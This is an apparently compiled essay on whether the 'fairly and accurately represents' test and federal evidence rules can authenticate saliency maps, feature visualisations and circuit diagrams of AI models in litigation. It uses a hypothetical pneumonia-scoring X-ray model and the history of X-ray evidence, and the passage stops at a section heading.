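# Can the "fairly and accurately represents" test certify pictures of an AI model's internals in court or in an audit?

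## The legal test and the pictures it would judge

In an American trial, an exhibit is an object, document or picture that a party shows to the judge or jury. The party offering it, called the proponent, must first lay a foundation, which is testimony or other proof that the exhibit is fit for use. For photographs, maps and diagrams, the foundation has long been a witness's sworn statement that the picture "fairly and accurately represents" its subject.

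AI researchers make pictures too. Some colour the parts of an X-ray that supposedly influenced a computer's diagnosis, and others show the internal parts of an AI system as boxes and arrows. A party to a lawsuit about such a system, or an auditor examining it outside court, may want to offer one of these pictures as evidence of what the system does. Judges developed the "fairly and accurately represents" test for things a witness can look at, such as a street corner or a knife, and it is not obvious that the test also works for these pictures.

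### Who decides what

Authentication is the part of the foundation that concerns an exhibit's identity. In federal court, Rule 901(a) of the Federal Rules of Evidence sets a low bar: the proponent needs enough evidence to support a finding that the item "is what the proponent claims it is". Matthew Bradley, a Colorado magistrate writing in Colorado Lawyer's *Substantive, Demonstrative, or Illustrative?* (2026), describes the judge as a gatekeeper who asks only whether a reasonable fact finder could find the exhibit authentic, even if the judge personally would not. The jury then decides for itself whether the exhibit is authentic and how much weight to give it. The opponent can challenge the exhibit before the jury through cross-examination and contrary evidence.

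Under Rule 104(a), in the U.S. Courts' official print of the rules, the judge alone decides whether a witness is qualified and whether evidence is admissible. When the relevance of evidence depends on some further fact, Rule 104(b) requires the proponent only to offer enough proof for a jury to find that fact. Either rule could govern whether a picture of an AI system accurately represents it.

Exhibits also differ in what a jury may do with them. A jury may use substantive evidence to find a disputed fact. An illustrative aid only helps people follow the evidence or the argument, and is not itself evidence. The older word "demonstrative" has been used for both. New York's judges use it for aids, while Bradley reserves it for exhibits with probative value of their own. In its *Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules of Evidence*, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules explained that it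 chose "illustrative aid" because courts had read "demonstrative evidence" in different ways. The confusion has had consequences. Howard and Barnum (2016), two critics of how law schools teach the subject, describe a case that an appeals court reversed because one demonstrative exhibit was used improperly. The defence had won the first trial, but the plaintiff won $11 million in the second.

### The wording of the test

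New York has one of the clearest statements of the test. Rule 11.03, in the Guide to New York Evidence's *Demonstrative Evidence*, requires a visual aid to be "a fair and accurate depiction or representation" of its purported subject and to help the fact finder understand a witness's testimony or a party's case. The accompanying note treats the first requirement as authentication, under which the exhibit "must fairly and accurately represent what its proponent claims it represents". The judge may still exclude an exhibit that meets both requirements.

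"Fairly" leaves room for differences between the picture and its subject. In a 1908 murder case, *People v. Del Vermo*, New York's highest court let prosecutors show the jury a model of a knife, because a model need only fairly represent the original. A later court accepted a diagram of an electrical system on similar grounds. Minor differences do not matter, but a difference that nobody can explain or show to be inconsequential may lead a court to exclude the exhibit. In *People v. Cohen* (1980), the high court held that the trial judge had erred in admitting the results of firing a weapon at animal skins, because nobody had proved that the skins resembled the victim's skin.

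With a photograph, the usual foundation has three parts:

- The witness knows the subject. The Michigan Judicial Institute's *Photographic Evidence* requires a person familiar with the scene or object. That person need not have taken the picture, as a federal appeals court held in a 1981 bank robbery case that the treatise chapter *Photographs* cites.
- The picture is accurate. According to The Florida Bar, this has shrunk in practice to a single question, whether the photograph fairly and accurately depicts its subject. Once the witness agrees, the judge admits the photograph and leaves any challenge to the other side.
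- The picture shows the subject as it was at the relevant time. The model question in the Texas Children's Commission's *Trial Skills Building Blocks* (2025) asks about a road intersection "as it appeared on the evening of November 30, 2004".

Lawyers can run through all this in under a minute, but a picture can still fail the test if no witness has the required knowledge. The Guide to New York Evidence's *Photographs* discusses *People v. Price* (2017), a robbery case in which prosecutors offered a picture from an internet profile that supposedly belonged to the defendant. The victim could not identify the weapon in it as the robber's, and no other witness could testify that the picture fairly and accurately represented the scene or that nobody had altered it. New York's highest court held that the prosecutors had failed to authenticate it.

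The phrase "fairly and accurately represents" comes from state law and the common law, the rules judges build up case by case. It does not appear in Federal Rule 107, the rule on illustrative aids that took effect in December 2024, which requires the judge to weigh an aid's usefulness against dangers such as unfair prejudice and confusion. It is also absent from the text of Rule 901(a), although federal judges often accept the familiar question as one way of satisfying that rule. State law is changing too. North Dakota Courts' *Rule 107. Illustrative Aids*, in force since March 2026, copies the federal wording, while Colorado had no equivalent when Bradley wrote. A lawyer who plans to rely on the phrase should therefore first check which jurisdiction's law applies.

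### Models, weights and three kinds of picture

An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes from training on examples rather than from instructions a programmer wrote. Training sets a very large number of values, called weights, which determine how the model turns an input into an output. As it processes each input, the model computes many intermediate numbers, called activations. A model that reads chest X-rays uses the same weights for every patient but computes different activations for each scan.

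Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers design the training process but almost never understand the mechanisms it produces. So a litigant who obtains every document the developer holds may still find no account of why the model gave a particular answer. Researchers have tried to explain such answers with several kinds of picture, three of which matter most here.

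A saliency map colours the parts of an input by their estimated effect on the model's output. On a chest X-ray, the colours are usually laid over the image, with warm colours where the estimated effect is strongest. Each map concerns one scan and one answer.

A feature visualisation shows what most strongly activates one part of a model. The picture may be synthetic, often a dreamlike texture, or a set of real images chosen from data, such as X-rays that all have the same letter in the same corner. It concerns the model in general, not any one patient.

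A circuit diagram is a graph of the internal parts that supposedly produce a behaviour, with lines for the influences between them. A diagram of a chest-scan model might have a box labelled "corner letter" with an arrow towards the final score. The researcher writes the labels and chooses which parts to leave out.

Parties would offer these pictures because the alternatives are poor. A printout of the weights would be complete and accurate, but a jury couldn't use it. Error rates are easier to grasp, but they show how often a model fails, not why it failed one person. A plaintiff who has to show that a defect caused her injury needs that explanation. A defendant may want it just as much, to show that the model responded to the right part of the scan.

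### The chest-scan case

Suppose a woman goes to hospital with a fever and a cough. The hospital's AI model gives her chest X-ray a low score for pneumonia, so she goes home untreated. She does have pneumonia, and the delay harms her. She sues, claiming that the model relied on a marker in the corner of the scan instead of her lungs. Here, "relied" means that the score would have been different with a different marker or none. The marker is a small letter that tells radiologists which side of the body is which, and its style varies from site to site. She argues that the training scans with this style of marker came mostly from a clinic where hardly anyone had pneumonia, so the model learned to associate the style with not having pneumonia. Her expert has run a saliency tool on the scan, and the resulting map shows the corner in bright red and the lungs in dull blue.

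The theory is plausible. Computer scientists call this failure shortcut learning, in which a model relies on a feature that happens to go along with the right answer in its training data. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained models on X-rays from hospitals with very different rates of the disease. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the scans from Mount Sinai and 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Ranking the pooled scans by hospital alone scored 0.861, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A model could easily do this sorting, since one trained to identify a scan's source was right for more than 99.9% of the scans from each of the two institutions.

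Zech and colleagues made heat maps to see how a model identified the hospital a scan came from, and some of the maps illustrate the influence of side markers. The maps came from that model, not from one that diagnosed pneumonia. Many other regions of the scan also contributed, so the team had to subtract an average from each map before the markers stood out. The maps would be a tempting exhibit for the plaintiff, but they don't show which model they came from or that the team subtracted an average.

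More recent work leaves the same kind of doubt. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, attached small classifiers at 17 points inside a medical model to see how its confidence built up from layer to layer. In scans tested for collapsed lung, the curves resembled those that earlier researchers had linked to a diffuse shortcut, such as the noise pattern of a particular make of scanner. But the scans came from two makes of scanner, and those from one make also had an "R" marker in the corner, which could itself act as a shortcut. The team concluded that it could not tell from its plots which kind of shortcut the model was using. Only four of the test scans from that make came from patients recorded as having a collapsed lung. If researchers with full access to a model and no client could not separate the effect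 of the marker from that of the scanner, the plaintiff's expert should expect hard questions about one red corner. *RoentMod* (2025), which introduces a tool for editing synthetic changes into chest X-rays, also points out that existing interpretability tools can help to identify shortcuts but cannot measure how much they affect a model's performance.

### Accurate to what?

A witness who authenticates a photograph of an intersection compares it with a memory of the place. The plaintiff's expert has no such memory, because nobody perceives what goes on inside a model except through tools like the one that made the picture. The expert can print out every weight and every activation, which is more than a doctor can do with a living brain. But the map is supposed to show which of those numbers mattered to the answer, and no one can see that by looking at them. A second tool may help, but then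 the expert is comparing one picture with another.

New York law allows for photographs whose subject no witness saw. An expert may testify that such a photograph truly represents what was in front of the camera, and federal courts similarly accept proof that an imaging process is reliable. To use this approach for a saliency picture, the proponent must first say which of three things the picture is supposed to represent accurately. The parties can then dispute whether the saliency tool is enough like a camera for these rules to apply.

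The exhibit may be a true copy of what the tool produced when the expert ran it on this scan. The person who ran the tool can testify to that from personal knowledge, much as the victim in *People v. Rodriguez* (2022) could confirm that screenshots matched the text messages she had received. This is easy to prove but has little value alone, because the output of a faulty tool that colored the corner red on every X-ray would also meet this standard.

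The expert believes that the marker drove the score, and the saliency map conveys that belief. This may be all the law requires of an illustrative aid. Bradley writes in Colorado Lawyer that the sponsoring witness must confirm that the aid accurately portrays the testimony, but that not every detail need be exact. He cites a case in which police officers used slightly different hand-drawn diagrams of the same basement. Pennsylvania's highest court likewise allowed a computer animation of an expert's opinion in *Commonwealth v. Serge* (2006). But if the map only has to match the opinion, the saliency tool adds nothing to the foundation, because the expert could circle the marker in red by hand and portray the opinion just as accurately.

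If the picture is meant to represent the model itself, it is accurate only if the marker changed the score. Researchers call this faithfulness, meaning how closely a picture matches what the model computes, as distinct from how plausible it looks. Sharkey and colleagues treat any description of a model's parts as a hypothesis that researchers must test. An obvious test in the chest-scan case is to cover the marker, run the model on the scan again and see whether the score changes.

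These are easy to confuse. *CXR-Net* (2021), which presents a Covid-19 screening system, says that saliency maps were used "to depict visually the decisions made by the ensemble model" and that the maps highlight areas the model uses to classify a scan. Those statements describe the model, but the reader sees only the output of a tool. The paper also cautions that a radiologist and an AI system may differ on which regions of an X-ray matter. A map that highlights the diseased part of a lung will therefore look right to a doctor whether or not it is faithful to the model, and a faithful map may look absurd because it highlights a corner of the image.

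Courts disagree, mostly without noticing, about how much of this a proponent must prove to authenticate the map. Johnson (2025), in *What Authentication Requires*, separates two readings of Rule 901(a). On what he calls the descriptive reading, the proponent must support only the claim that the witness actually makes. In his example, the California murder case *People v. Walker*, prosecutors offered pictures of handguns from the defendant's phone but could not show that any of the guns was the murder weapon, or even real. The appeals court upheld the photographs as "just that––gun photos found on defendant's phone". On the prescriptive reading, which Johnson finds in most of the cases, the proponent must support every fact on which the exhibit's relevance depends.

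Under the descriptive reading, the plaintiff can satisfy Rule 901 by having her expert testify that the map is the output of a named tool run on her scan. Under the prescriptive reading, the map matters only if it reflects what the model did, so she needs evidence of faithfulness before the jury sees it. Johnson prefers the descriptive reading. He argues that it doesn't ask too little of proponents, because relevance and the separate rule on expert testimony still guard against worthless exhibits. Even under his version, a cautious expert who will say only what an exhibit "might be" has not authenticated it.

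According to its *Report to the Standing Committee* (2025), the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules wanted the note to a proposed federal rule on machine-generated evidence to emphasise that machine learning raises a problem of reliability, not authenticity. If judges treat saliency maps the same way, the plaintiff's expert could authenticate the map with the red corner in a few sentences but would still have to persuade the judge that the method behind it works.

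## Choosing what the picture is offered to prove, and the rule that follows

A plaintiff with one saliency map has four main ways to put it before a federal jury. Her lawyer can show it to help jurors follow the expert's testimony, offer it as proof that the marker lowered the score, present it as the output of an accurate process, or use it to summarize more numbers than anyone could read out in court. The choice determines how much the lawyer must prove first and how the jury may use the map's red corner.

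### Two standards of proof

When Rule 104(a) leaves a question to the judge, *Bourjaily v. United States* (1987) requires the proponent to meet the preponderance of the evidence standard, which means more likely than not. Rule 104(b) sets a lower standard. Suppose a judge hears about the saliency tool and thinks it probably doesn't work, but a sensible juror could disagree. The judge would exclude the map under Rule 104(a) but let the jury see it under Rule 104(b).

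Courts sometimes confuse the two. In *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, Furman (2026), the committee's chair, describes decisions in which judges wrongly treated requirements for admissibility as conditions of relevance and so applied the weaker standard. Many courts had made a similar mistake with expert testimony, treating Rule 702's requirements as matters for the jury to weigh, so a 2023 amendment added the words "more likely than not" to the rule.

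In May 2026 the committee voted unanimously to recommend publishing changes to Rules 104(a) and 104(b) for public comment. Rule 104(a) would state the preponderance standard explicitly. Rule 104(b) would drop the idea of conditional relevance, which the committee considers confusing because all relevance depends on some condition. The judge would instead ask whether a jury could reasonably find that the evidence makes an important fact more or less probable. For the saliency map, the judge would apply the weaker 104(b) standard to whether a red corner has any bearing on the marker theory, and the stricter 104(a) standard to whether the expert's method works. Rule 702 already requires the judge to decide whether the method works, so the plaintiff should not plan on the weaker standard.

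| Route | What the proponent must show | Standard of proof | What the picture may prove | May jurors take it to deliberations? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative aid (Rule 107) | The picture helps jurors understand evidence or argument, and dangers such as confusion do not substantially outweigh that help | The judge weighs help against danger | Nothing by itself | Only if all parties consent or the judge finds good cause |
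| Expert evidence (Rule 702) | A qualified expert has sufficient data and a reliable method, and applied it reliably | More likely than not, in the judge's view | A disputed fact, such as the marker's effect on the score | Usually, if the judge admits the picture itself |
| Output of an accurate process (Rule 901(b)(9)) | How the process works, and that it produces an accurate result | Enough for a reasonable jury to find it | That the picture is authentic; its content must still pass the other rules | Usually, if it passes those rules too |
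| Summary of voluminous data (Rule 1006) | The underlying material is admissible and too bulky to examine conveniently in court, and the other side can inspect it | More likely than not, in the judge's view | What the underlying material contains | Usually |

### An aid to the expert's testimony

Rule 107 is the easiest route, because it allows the map unless its dangers substantially outweigh its usefulness. In its note to the rule, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules singles out the danger that an aid "might appear to be substantive evidence of a disputed event". A saliency map carries more of this risk than a hand-drawn chart, because a juror could easily mistake the red patch for something a machine had detected.

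Glover, Patel and Yu (2025), in *How New Rule On Illustrative Aids Is Faring In Federal Courts*, counted at least 18 decisions that addressed Rule 107 in its first ten months. In *Heil v. Batie Cattle Co.*, a Nebraska judge refused to exclude an expert's computer-generated images and animations because the rule allowed them as illustrative aids. In *Gardens v. United States*, the Court of Federal Claims found it consistent to let a party illustrate its case with charts and tables while refusing to rely on them as evidence. So if a plaintiff's only sign of the marker's effect was a map shown under Rule 107, and the hospital argued that she had no evidence of that effect, the map would not count as evidence.

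The ruling closest to the chest-scan case came in *Automated Management Systems v. Rappaport Hertz Cherson Rosenthal*, a trade secrets dispute over two computer programs. A New York federal judge held that videos made from screenshots of the programs could be substantive evidence if the party authenticated the screenshots, and could still serve as aids if it didn't. A saliency map differs from a screenshot because it is supposed to show what happens inside the model rather than what any user would see.

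Letting jurors have the picture during deliberations raises a separate problem. In *Roland Corp. v. inMusic Brands*, jurors had the patent owner's infringement chart while they deliberated. The Federal Circuit held that any error was harmless because the chart did not differ in substance from testimony and documents already in evidence. The same error would be harder to excuse with a saliency map. The expert may have discussed only the corner, but the map also puts faint colours on the heart and ribs, and jurors could use those to develop theories that no witness had discussed.

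Rule 107 lets the judge decide whether a party must disclose an aid in advance. Glover and colleagues cite *United States v. Agbaje*, in which prosecutors used an aid in closing argument without first showing it to the defence. That decision is weak support for presenting a saliency map without notice, because it dates from August 2024, before Rule 107 took effect, and the aid only summarised evidence the jury had already heard. The committee acknowledges in its note that when a complex aid appears suddenly, the other side may have too little time to analyse it. An opponent who expects a saliency map should ask for it early, along with the settings that produced it.

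### Commonwealth v. Serge

*Commonwealth v. Serge* (2006) shows what a lawyer gains and gives up by claiming only that a picture depicts an expert's opinion. FindLaw's *Commonwealth of Pennsylvania v. Michael Serge* contains the full opinions. In January 2001 Serge, a former lieutenant of detectives in Scranton, shot his wife three times in their home, killing her. He claimed at trial that she had attacked him with a knife. Prosecutors argued that he had used his police experience to stage the scene by moving her body and placing a knife near it. They showed the jury a fifteen-second computer animation of their theory.

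Three witnesses authenticated the animation. Randy Matzkanin, director of operations at the animation company, explained how he had recreated the room from police measurements and photographs and added stock human figures. He sent a rough draft to the prosecution and made many changes until the animation matched the opinions of the crime scene reconstructionist Brad Beach and the forensic pathologist Gary Ross. Both experts testified that it fairly and accurately illustrated their conclusions.

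Serge objected to six details: his wife's kneeling pose, the position of her left arm, his own position, his two-handed grip on the gun, his combat-style crouch, and a knife that appeared in the last scene but never in her hand. Some of these details had evidence behind them. Ross inferred her kneeling pose from the paths of the bullets, the lack of soot or gunpowder, and a scrape on her cheek that fitted a fall of eighteen to twenty-four inches onto her glasses. The knife reflected the prosecution's theory that Serge had put it there afterwards. But the court accepted that cross-examination had exposed other details, such as the exact position of each body part, as unfounded or as "an arbitrary choice where the data was unknown".

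The animation still passed the test because it accurately depicted the experts' opinions, which was all that prosecutors had claimed it showed. The invented arm position made it less certain that the killing happened as shown, but the animation still matched the experts' theory, and the court left such flaws to cross-examination. The court also noted that the animation had no sound, facial expressions or blood, and that the trial judge had warned jurors at length not to treat it as proof.

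The justices disagreed about whether cost should matter. The animation had cost between $10,000 and $20,000, and Serge's entire publicly funded defence budget was $10,000. He had not raised this disparity at trial, so he could not win on it, but most of the justices discussed it anyway. Chief Justice Cappy, concurring, wanted trial judges to consider whether the defence should have its own animation, which would often require public money. Justice Castille, in another concurrence, doubted that fifteen seconds of film had been worth the price. He suggested that the wisest course might be to exclude such evidence when the defence could not secure an equivalent. Justice Eakin disagreed with both: "Relevance, not money, is what makes something admissible." The majority held that a judge may consider the parties' relative means but has no duty to pay for a rival animation.

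With pictures of AI models, most of the expense is in responding to them. An expert who has the weights can produce a saliency map cheaply, but the other side needs its own expert and access to the same model. Suppose the developer of the chest-scan model offered a map with bright red lungs and a dull blue corner. A patient whose expert had no access to the weights could not test it. The *Serge* majority foresaw a similar problem when it wrote that a party's inability to examine the method matters more when the underlying programming affects the result, as it does in a simulation.

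### Drawing an opinion or calculating a result

*Serge* covers only animations. By the court's definition, an animation illustrates an opinion that a witness already holds, and the computer calculates nothing. In a simulation, a program applies formulas to data to reach a conclusion, such as how an earthquake would damage a building. The court described this as a result "that nobody can testify to with personal knowledge" and that does not represent any individual's opinion. Pennsylvania's *Frye* test requires scientific methods to be generally accepted by specialists. An animation does not have to pass it, although the opinion it illustrates does. The court did not decide how the test applies to simulations. Connecticut's highest court had already considered computer-enhanced photographs of a bite mark in *State v. Swinton* (2004).

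A saliency map belongs with the simulations because the expert learns the result by looking at the map. The tool applies a formula to the scan and the weights and colours the corner red. Matzkanin redrew his animation until it matched the experts' opinions, and that made it a better exhibit. But an expert who kept changing the settings of a saliency tool until the corner turned red would destroy the map's value as evidence about the model.

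The plaintiff's expert could still honestly use the map as an illustration if she first formed her opinion without it, by covering the marker and rerunning the model. She should explain this on the stand, because jurors will otherwise assume that she reached her opinion from the map.

Synthetic feature visualisations are calculated too. A program repeatedly adjusts an image until it activates one part of the model as strongly as possible, and no witness had an opinion about the resulting texture beforehand. When the picture consists of real X-rays, a hospital could authenticate each one. But a program chose them by ranking a whole collection, so the claim that they activate the part most strongly is a calculated result. The expert gives her own opinion when she says what the chosen X-rays have in common.

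A circuit diagram is partly drawn and partly calculated. Software usually measures how much one part of the model influences another, and those measurements are results, like the colours in a saliency map. The labels and omissions are the researcher's choices, which she can explain and defend much as Beach and Ross defended their opinions. A lawyer who offers the diagram should lay separate foundations for the measurements and the choices, because viewers may otherwise trust a label such as "corner letter" just because the arrow next to it was measured.

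None of this makes the calculated pictures more objective. Castille warned in *Serge* that a computer's output always depends on the people who write the program, enter the data and interpret the product. The majority was reassured by an experiment published in 1999, in which computer animations had a negligible effect on jurors when the animations presented no new information. That reassurance doesn't apply to a saliency map offered as proof, because the plaintiff wants to use it to give jurors information that no witness could otherwise give them.

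### Proving that the method works

If the map is a calculated result and the plaintiff offers it to prove that the marker lowered the score, she needs Rule 702. Her expert must be qualified, and she must show that it is more likely than not that:

- the expert's specialised knowledge will help the jury;
- the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data, which here include the original scan and the version of the model that scored it;
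- the method is reliable, meaning that the saliency tool picks out what really changes the output of models like this one;
- the expert applied the method reliably to this scan.

Testimony that the expert ran the software correctly covers only part of the last item.

Rule 901(b)(9) looks like an easier alternative. It allows a party to authenticate an item with evidence "describing a process or system and showing that it produces an accurate result". That wording fits a picture-making tool, and the rule has a low standard of proof. Yet lawyers seem to rely on the provision rarely. A 2026 essay in the Texas Law Review, *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, found only 19 federal opinions on it issued between January 2020 and April 2026, 12 civil and 7 criminal. The party offering the evidence had used the provision in two of them. In eight, the opponent brought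 it up, often to argue that the proponent should have used it. Courts found the evidence admissible, or potentially so, in 12 of the 19 cases. Thirteen opinions mentioned the testimony of a witness with knowledge as another way to authenticate the item.

The sample leaves out every case in which nobody objected or no judge wrote an opinion, so it cannot show how often lawyers use the provision. It is more useful for showing how judges read the provision. Several demanded proof of reliability, which is much more than authentication normally requires. The Ninth Circuit wrote that a party offering certain Google Earth evidence "would have to establish Google Earth's reliability and accuracy". In *Loma Deli Grocery Corp. v. United States* (2021), a New York federal court suggested that a party would need an expert report to authenticate an algorithm's output, though not the underlying data. On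 that view, the plaintiff would need an expert to authenticate the map but not the chest X-ray.

Only one of the 19 cases involved AI. In *United States v. Gogic* (2025), prosecutors had spreadsheets of encrypted messages that someone had allegedly used AI to decrypt and organise. The judge refused to admit them wholesale because the government's certificate did not establish where the information came from or whether it was reliable. Daniel Capra, the law professor who serves as the evidence committee's reporter, has noted that one could call this an error because the judge treated reliability as a question of authenticity. Another law professor, Edward Imwinkelried, wants to repeal the provision for that reason. Capra agrees that the provision is in the wrong place but worries that it might still be needed for simple machines such as electric scales.

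The provision suits saliency tools badly because their results are harder to check than a scale's. Anyone can check a scale with an object of known weight, but there is no such reference for what mattered to a model's answer unless researchers build a model with a known flaw and see whether the tool finds it. An expert has to explain that sort of test, and the expert's testimony must also satisfy Rule 702, so using the provision does not avoid the Rule 702 hearing.

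### A summary of the numbers

A lawyer might try to call the map a summary under Rule 1006, because a chest-scan model's weights and activations are voluminous. The rule covers charts and calculations that prove the content of material too bulky to examine in court. Glover and colleagues give the example of *Mary B. v. Kovol* (2025), in which an Alaska federal court admitted charts of how many placements children in state custody had been through over six years. The underlying data was admissible and could not be conveniently examined at trial.

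Those charts counted things already in the records. Two clerks counting the same placements should reach the same total, but two saliency tools can produce different maps from the same scan and the same weights, because each defines the importance of a part of the input differently. The model contains no record of importance for the map to summarise. Some simpler exhibits fit much better, such as a chart of a year's logged scores sorted by marker style. A set of X-rays chosen by activation might also qualify if the expert states the selection rule and the other side can inspect the whole collection.

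That right of inspection could be a drawback for a developer. A party that summarises activations must let its opponents examine or copy the originals, and developers usually treat a model's internals as trade secrets. The judge can also require the lawyer to use Rule 107 instead if the exhibit is really a teaching aid.

### The draft rule on AI evidence

This assumes that the plaintiff has an expert on the stand. But suppose the hospital's software prints a heat map beside every score, and the hospital calls a technician who can testify only that he pressed the button. Rule 702 does not clearly apply, because the technician offers no expert opinion. The committee's proposed Rule 707 would fill this gap.

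The version published in August 2025 covered "machine-generated evidence", a phrase that most commenters thought too broad. Furman sets out the revision of May 2026, which has five parts:

- Part (a) applies to "a product of artificial intelligence" offered without an expert, if Rule 702 would govern the same content coming from a witness. The proponent must meet Rule 702's four requirements of helpfulness, sufficient data, reliable methods and reliable application.
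- Part (b) ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional circumstances the judge may accept other proof of everything except helpfulness.
- Part (c) requires reasonable notice, so that the other side has a fair chance to respond.
- Part (d) exempts facts that a judge may accept without proof.
- Part (e) defines artificial intelligence as a "machine-based system" that can, for objectives set by humans, "make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments".

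The committee's draft note would have judges consider, among other things, whether the developer's training data represents the relevant population, whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, and whether the other side can reproduce its output. A certificate under Rule 902(13) would not be enough, because it covers authenticity but not reliability. Under the note, evidence that satisfies Rule 702 or 707 automatically satisfies Rule 901(b)(9), but the reverse is not true.

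The note has a passage on systems whose results nobody can explain because the machine "has developed the ability to program itself". Under the note, the judge should find in most such cases that the proponent has not shown the method to be reliable. The proponent may still succeed by having an expert describe the training and by offering validation studies that show a low error rate. Read literally, the passage covers almost every modern neural network, including the chest-scan model. A party who wants to rely on the model's score might therefore offer a saliency map or circuit diagram as the missing explanation. That party would have to prove that the picture was faithful, which would often be harder than establishing a low error rate. But an error rate would not help the plaintiff, because her case depends on one scan.

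It is less clear whether a saliency map would itself be "a product of artificial intelligence", but the better reading seems to be that it would. The committee worried that unreliability could be "buried in the program", and a technician with a heat map presents that problem. The tool also cannot colour anything without running the model or using its weights, so the map is partly the model's product. The draft note describes AI as a process that makes predictions "or draw[s] inferences from existing data", and a tool that estimates which pixels mattered arguably does that. However, many saliency tools are fixed formulas that nobody trained, and the committee narrowed the rule to exclude ordinary software. A hospital could argue that the tool makes no prediction and merely describes a model that does.

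AI-written labels are an easier case. Researchers often have a language model look at the inputs that activate one part of a network and propose a name for that part. If the model looked at a hundred X-rays and wrote "corner letter", the label is its inference and the draft covers it, though the draft might not cover the measured arrows in the same circuit diagram. When an expert presents the diagram, Rule 702 applies whether or not the draft does, and she must show either that the labelling method is reliable or that she checked the labels herself.

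For now these arguments concern a draft rule. In May 2026 the committee decided against a new round of public comment and put the question to technology experts at its autumn meeting. According to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, the October symposium was meant to ask whether Rule 707 and a separate draft on deepfakes were necessary at all. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the committee opened its 15 October meeting in Boston with a panel on deepfakes, and that the deepfake rule remained an unapproved working draft. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the AI project.

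Even if the committee revives Rule 707, it will not arrive soon. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) put it more than three years away in May, and the Texas Law Review essay gives December 2029 as the earliest date. Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, argues in an abstract on Legal Theory Blog (*Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*, 2026) that existing rules already deal with experts who rely on AI but leave a gap for witnesses who are not experts, and that the states have not agreed on a solution either. A technician with a heat map may therefore face fewer questions about reliability than the plaintiff's expert, even though the technician knows less about what the colours mean.

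## How courts have treated images of things no witness could see

Long before AI, courts had to deal with pictures that nobody could check by eye. A doctor cannot swear that an X-ray of a broken thigh bone matches what he saw unless he has cut the leg open. Judges still came to accept X-rays, and later surveillance film and some computer-enhanced photographs. They have been warier of brain scans offered as lie detectors and of video sharpened by AI. A useful question about all of these is whether anyone could check the picture by some means other than the process that made it.

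### X-rays and the silent witness

Ordinary photographs caused a milder version of the problem. *Establishing Culpability* (Cole, 2017) draws on the legal historian Jennifer Mnookin, who found nineteenth-century judges praising photography as a mechanical process free of human bias. One court wrote, "We cannot conceive of a more impartial and truthful witness than the sun." But a picture with that much authority might leave the jury with nothing to decide. Mnookin suggests that courts partly solved this by admitting photographs only as illustrations of a witness's testimony. The "fairly and accurately represents" test fits that practice because it requires a person to vouch for the picture's accuracy.

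X-rays strained the arrangement almost as soon as Wilhelm Röntgen discovered them in November 1895. In February 1896, according to AuntMinnie's *Moments in Radiology History Part 5*, a Montreal physicist X-rayed a young man's leg to find a bullet that surgeons had missed. Within days the picture was in court, in the young man's lawsuit against the person who had shot him.

A Denver malpractice case, *Smith v. Grant*, followed later that year. James Smith had fallen from a ladder while trimming a tree, and a respected surgeon told him that his hip was only bruised and that he should exercise it. The encyclopedia entry *Harry Buckwalter* recounts that Smith's lawyer turned to Buckwalter, a newspaper photographer, and Chauncey Tennant, a doctor at a homeopathic college. Their X-rays showed a clear fracture, and the court admitted them. The equipment was not yet routine. Of the tubes the two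 men had ordered from a local lamp company that spring, the first lost its vacuum at once, and the second produced several negatives before the current melted a hole in the glass.

Cole also summarises the historian Tal Golan, who argues that litigants got X-rays admitted by presenting them as the product of fixed laws of nature. That left open what a party had to prove about any particular X-ray. In *Bruce v. Beall* (1897), a case about a man injured when an elevator fell, the Tennessee Supreme Court made admission depend on the skill and experience of the person who took the picture and testified about it. This was an early form of proof by process, since the witness had to know how to take an X-ray but did not have to have seen the bone.

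Nebraska's highest court thought that rule too narrow. A man with a badly healed leg had sued his doctors, and the trial judge excluded his X-ray because nobody had proved that the operator was competent or the apparatus sound. Albert (1902), in *Carlson v. Benton*, held that the judge was wrong to exclude it, because three doctors had testified that the X-ray truly represented the bones. He called proof about the operator and apparatus "far less satisfactory evidence" than testimony from witnesses who had compared the picture with the original.

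The doctors had made that comparison in different ways. Dr Robinson had felt the bones with his hands and Dr Arnold had examined them with X-rays, but the opinion does not say what Dr Hunt did. The court treated their testimony alike, although only Robinson's was clearly an independent check. If X-rays tended to show bones in the wrong place, Arnold's examination would have repeated the error, while Robinson's might have exposed it. Similarly, an expert who confirms a saliency map by running a similar saliency tool may repeat an error that both tools share, so changing the marker and rerunning the model is a more independent check.

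By 1915 courts accepted X-rays more readily. In *Lupton v. Southern Express Co* (1915), a platform truck had run over a man's foot, and his doctor showed the jury an X-ray of a broken toe. The Supreme Court of North Carolina quoted a legal encyclopedia's statement that nobody can verify an X-ray the way they can verify a camera picture, but it applied the rule for photographs anyway. The doctor had never said that the X-ray was accurate, but the judges inferred it from his experience and the rest of his testimony.

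He said that the only other sure way to learn whether a bone was broken was to operate. The inference was reasonable because doctors had had nearly twenty years to compare X-rays with what they saw in surgery and autopsy, so nobody needed to open this man's toe to check. Chief Justice Clark, concurring, endorsed the view that courts should use every new discovery once it has "passed beyond the experimental stage". He also recalled that his own court had once excluded ordinary photographs, by a divided vote, because it had never known of their use.

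Golan dates the last step to the late 1960s, when courts began to admit surveillance film that no human witness could vouch for. Under what became known as the "silent witness" theory, proof that the camera system worked replaced testimony from someone who had seen the event. Rule 901(b)(9) applies much the same idea to other processes by accepting proof that they produce an "accurate result".

The theory covers how a picture was made, which is only part of what a jury needs to know. X-rays had always needed expert interpretation. Cole writes that from the early 1990s, prosecutors with poor surveillance images began calling experts to interpret those too, and that some experts claimed, with little empirical support, that they could definitely identify the person pictured. Showing that the camera worked did not justify these claims.

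### The bite marks in State v. Swinton

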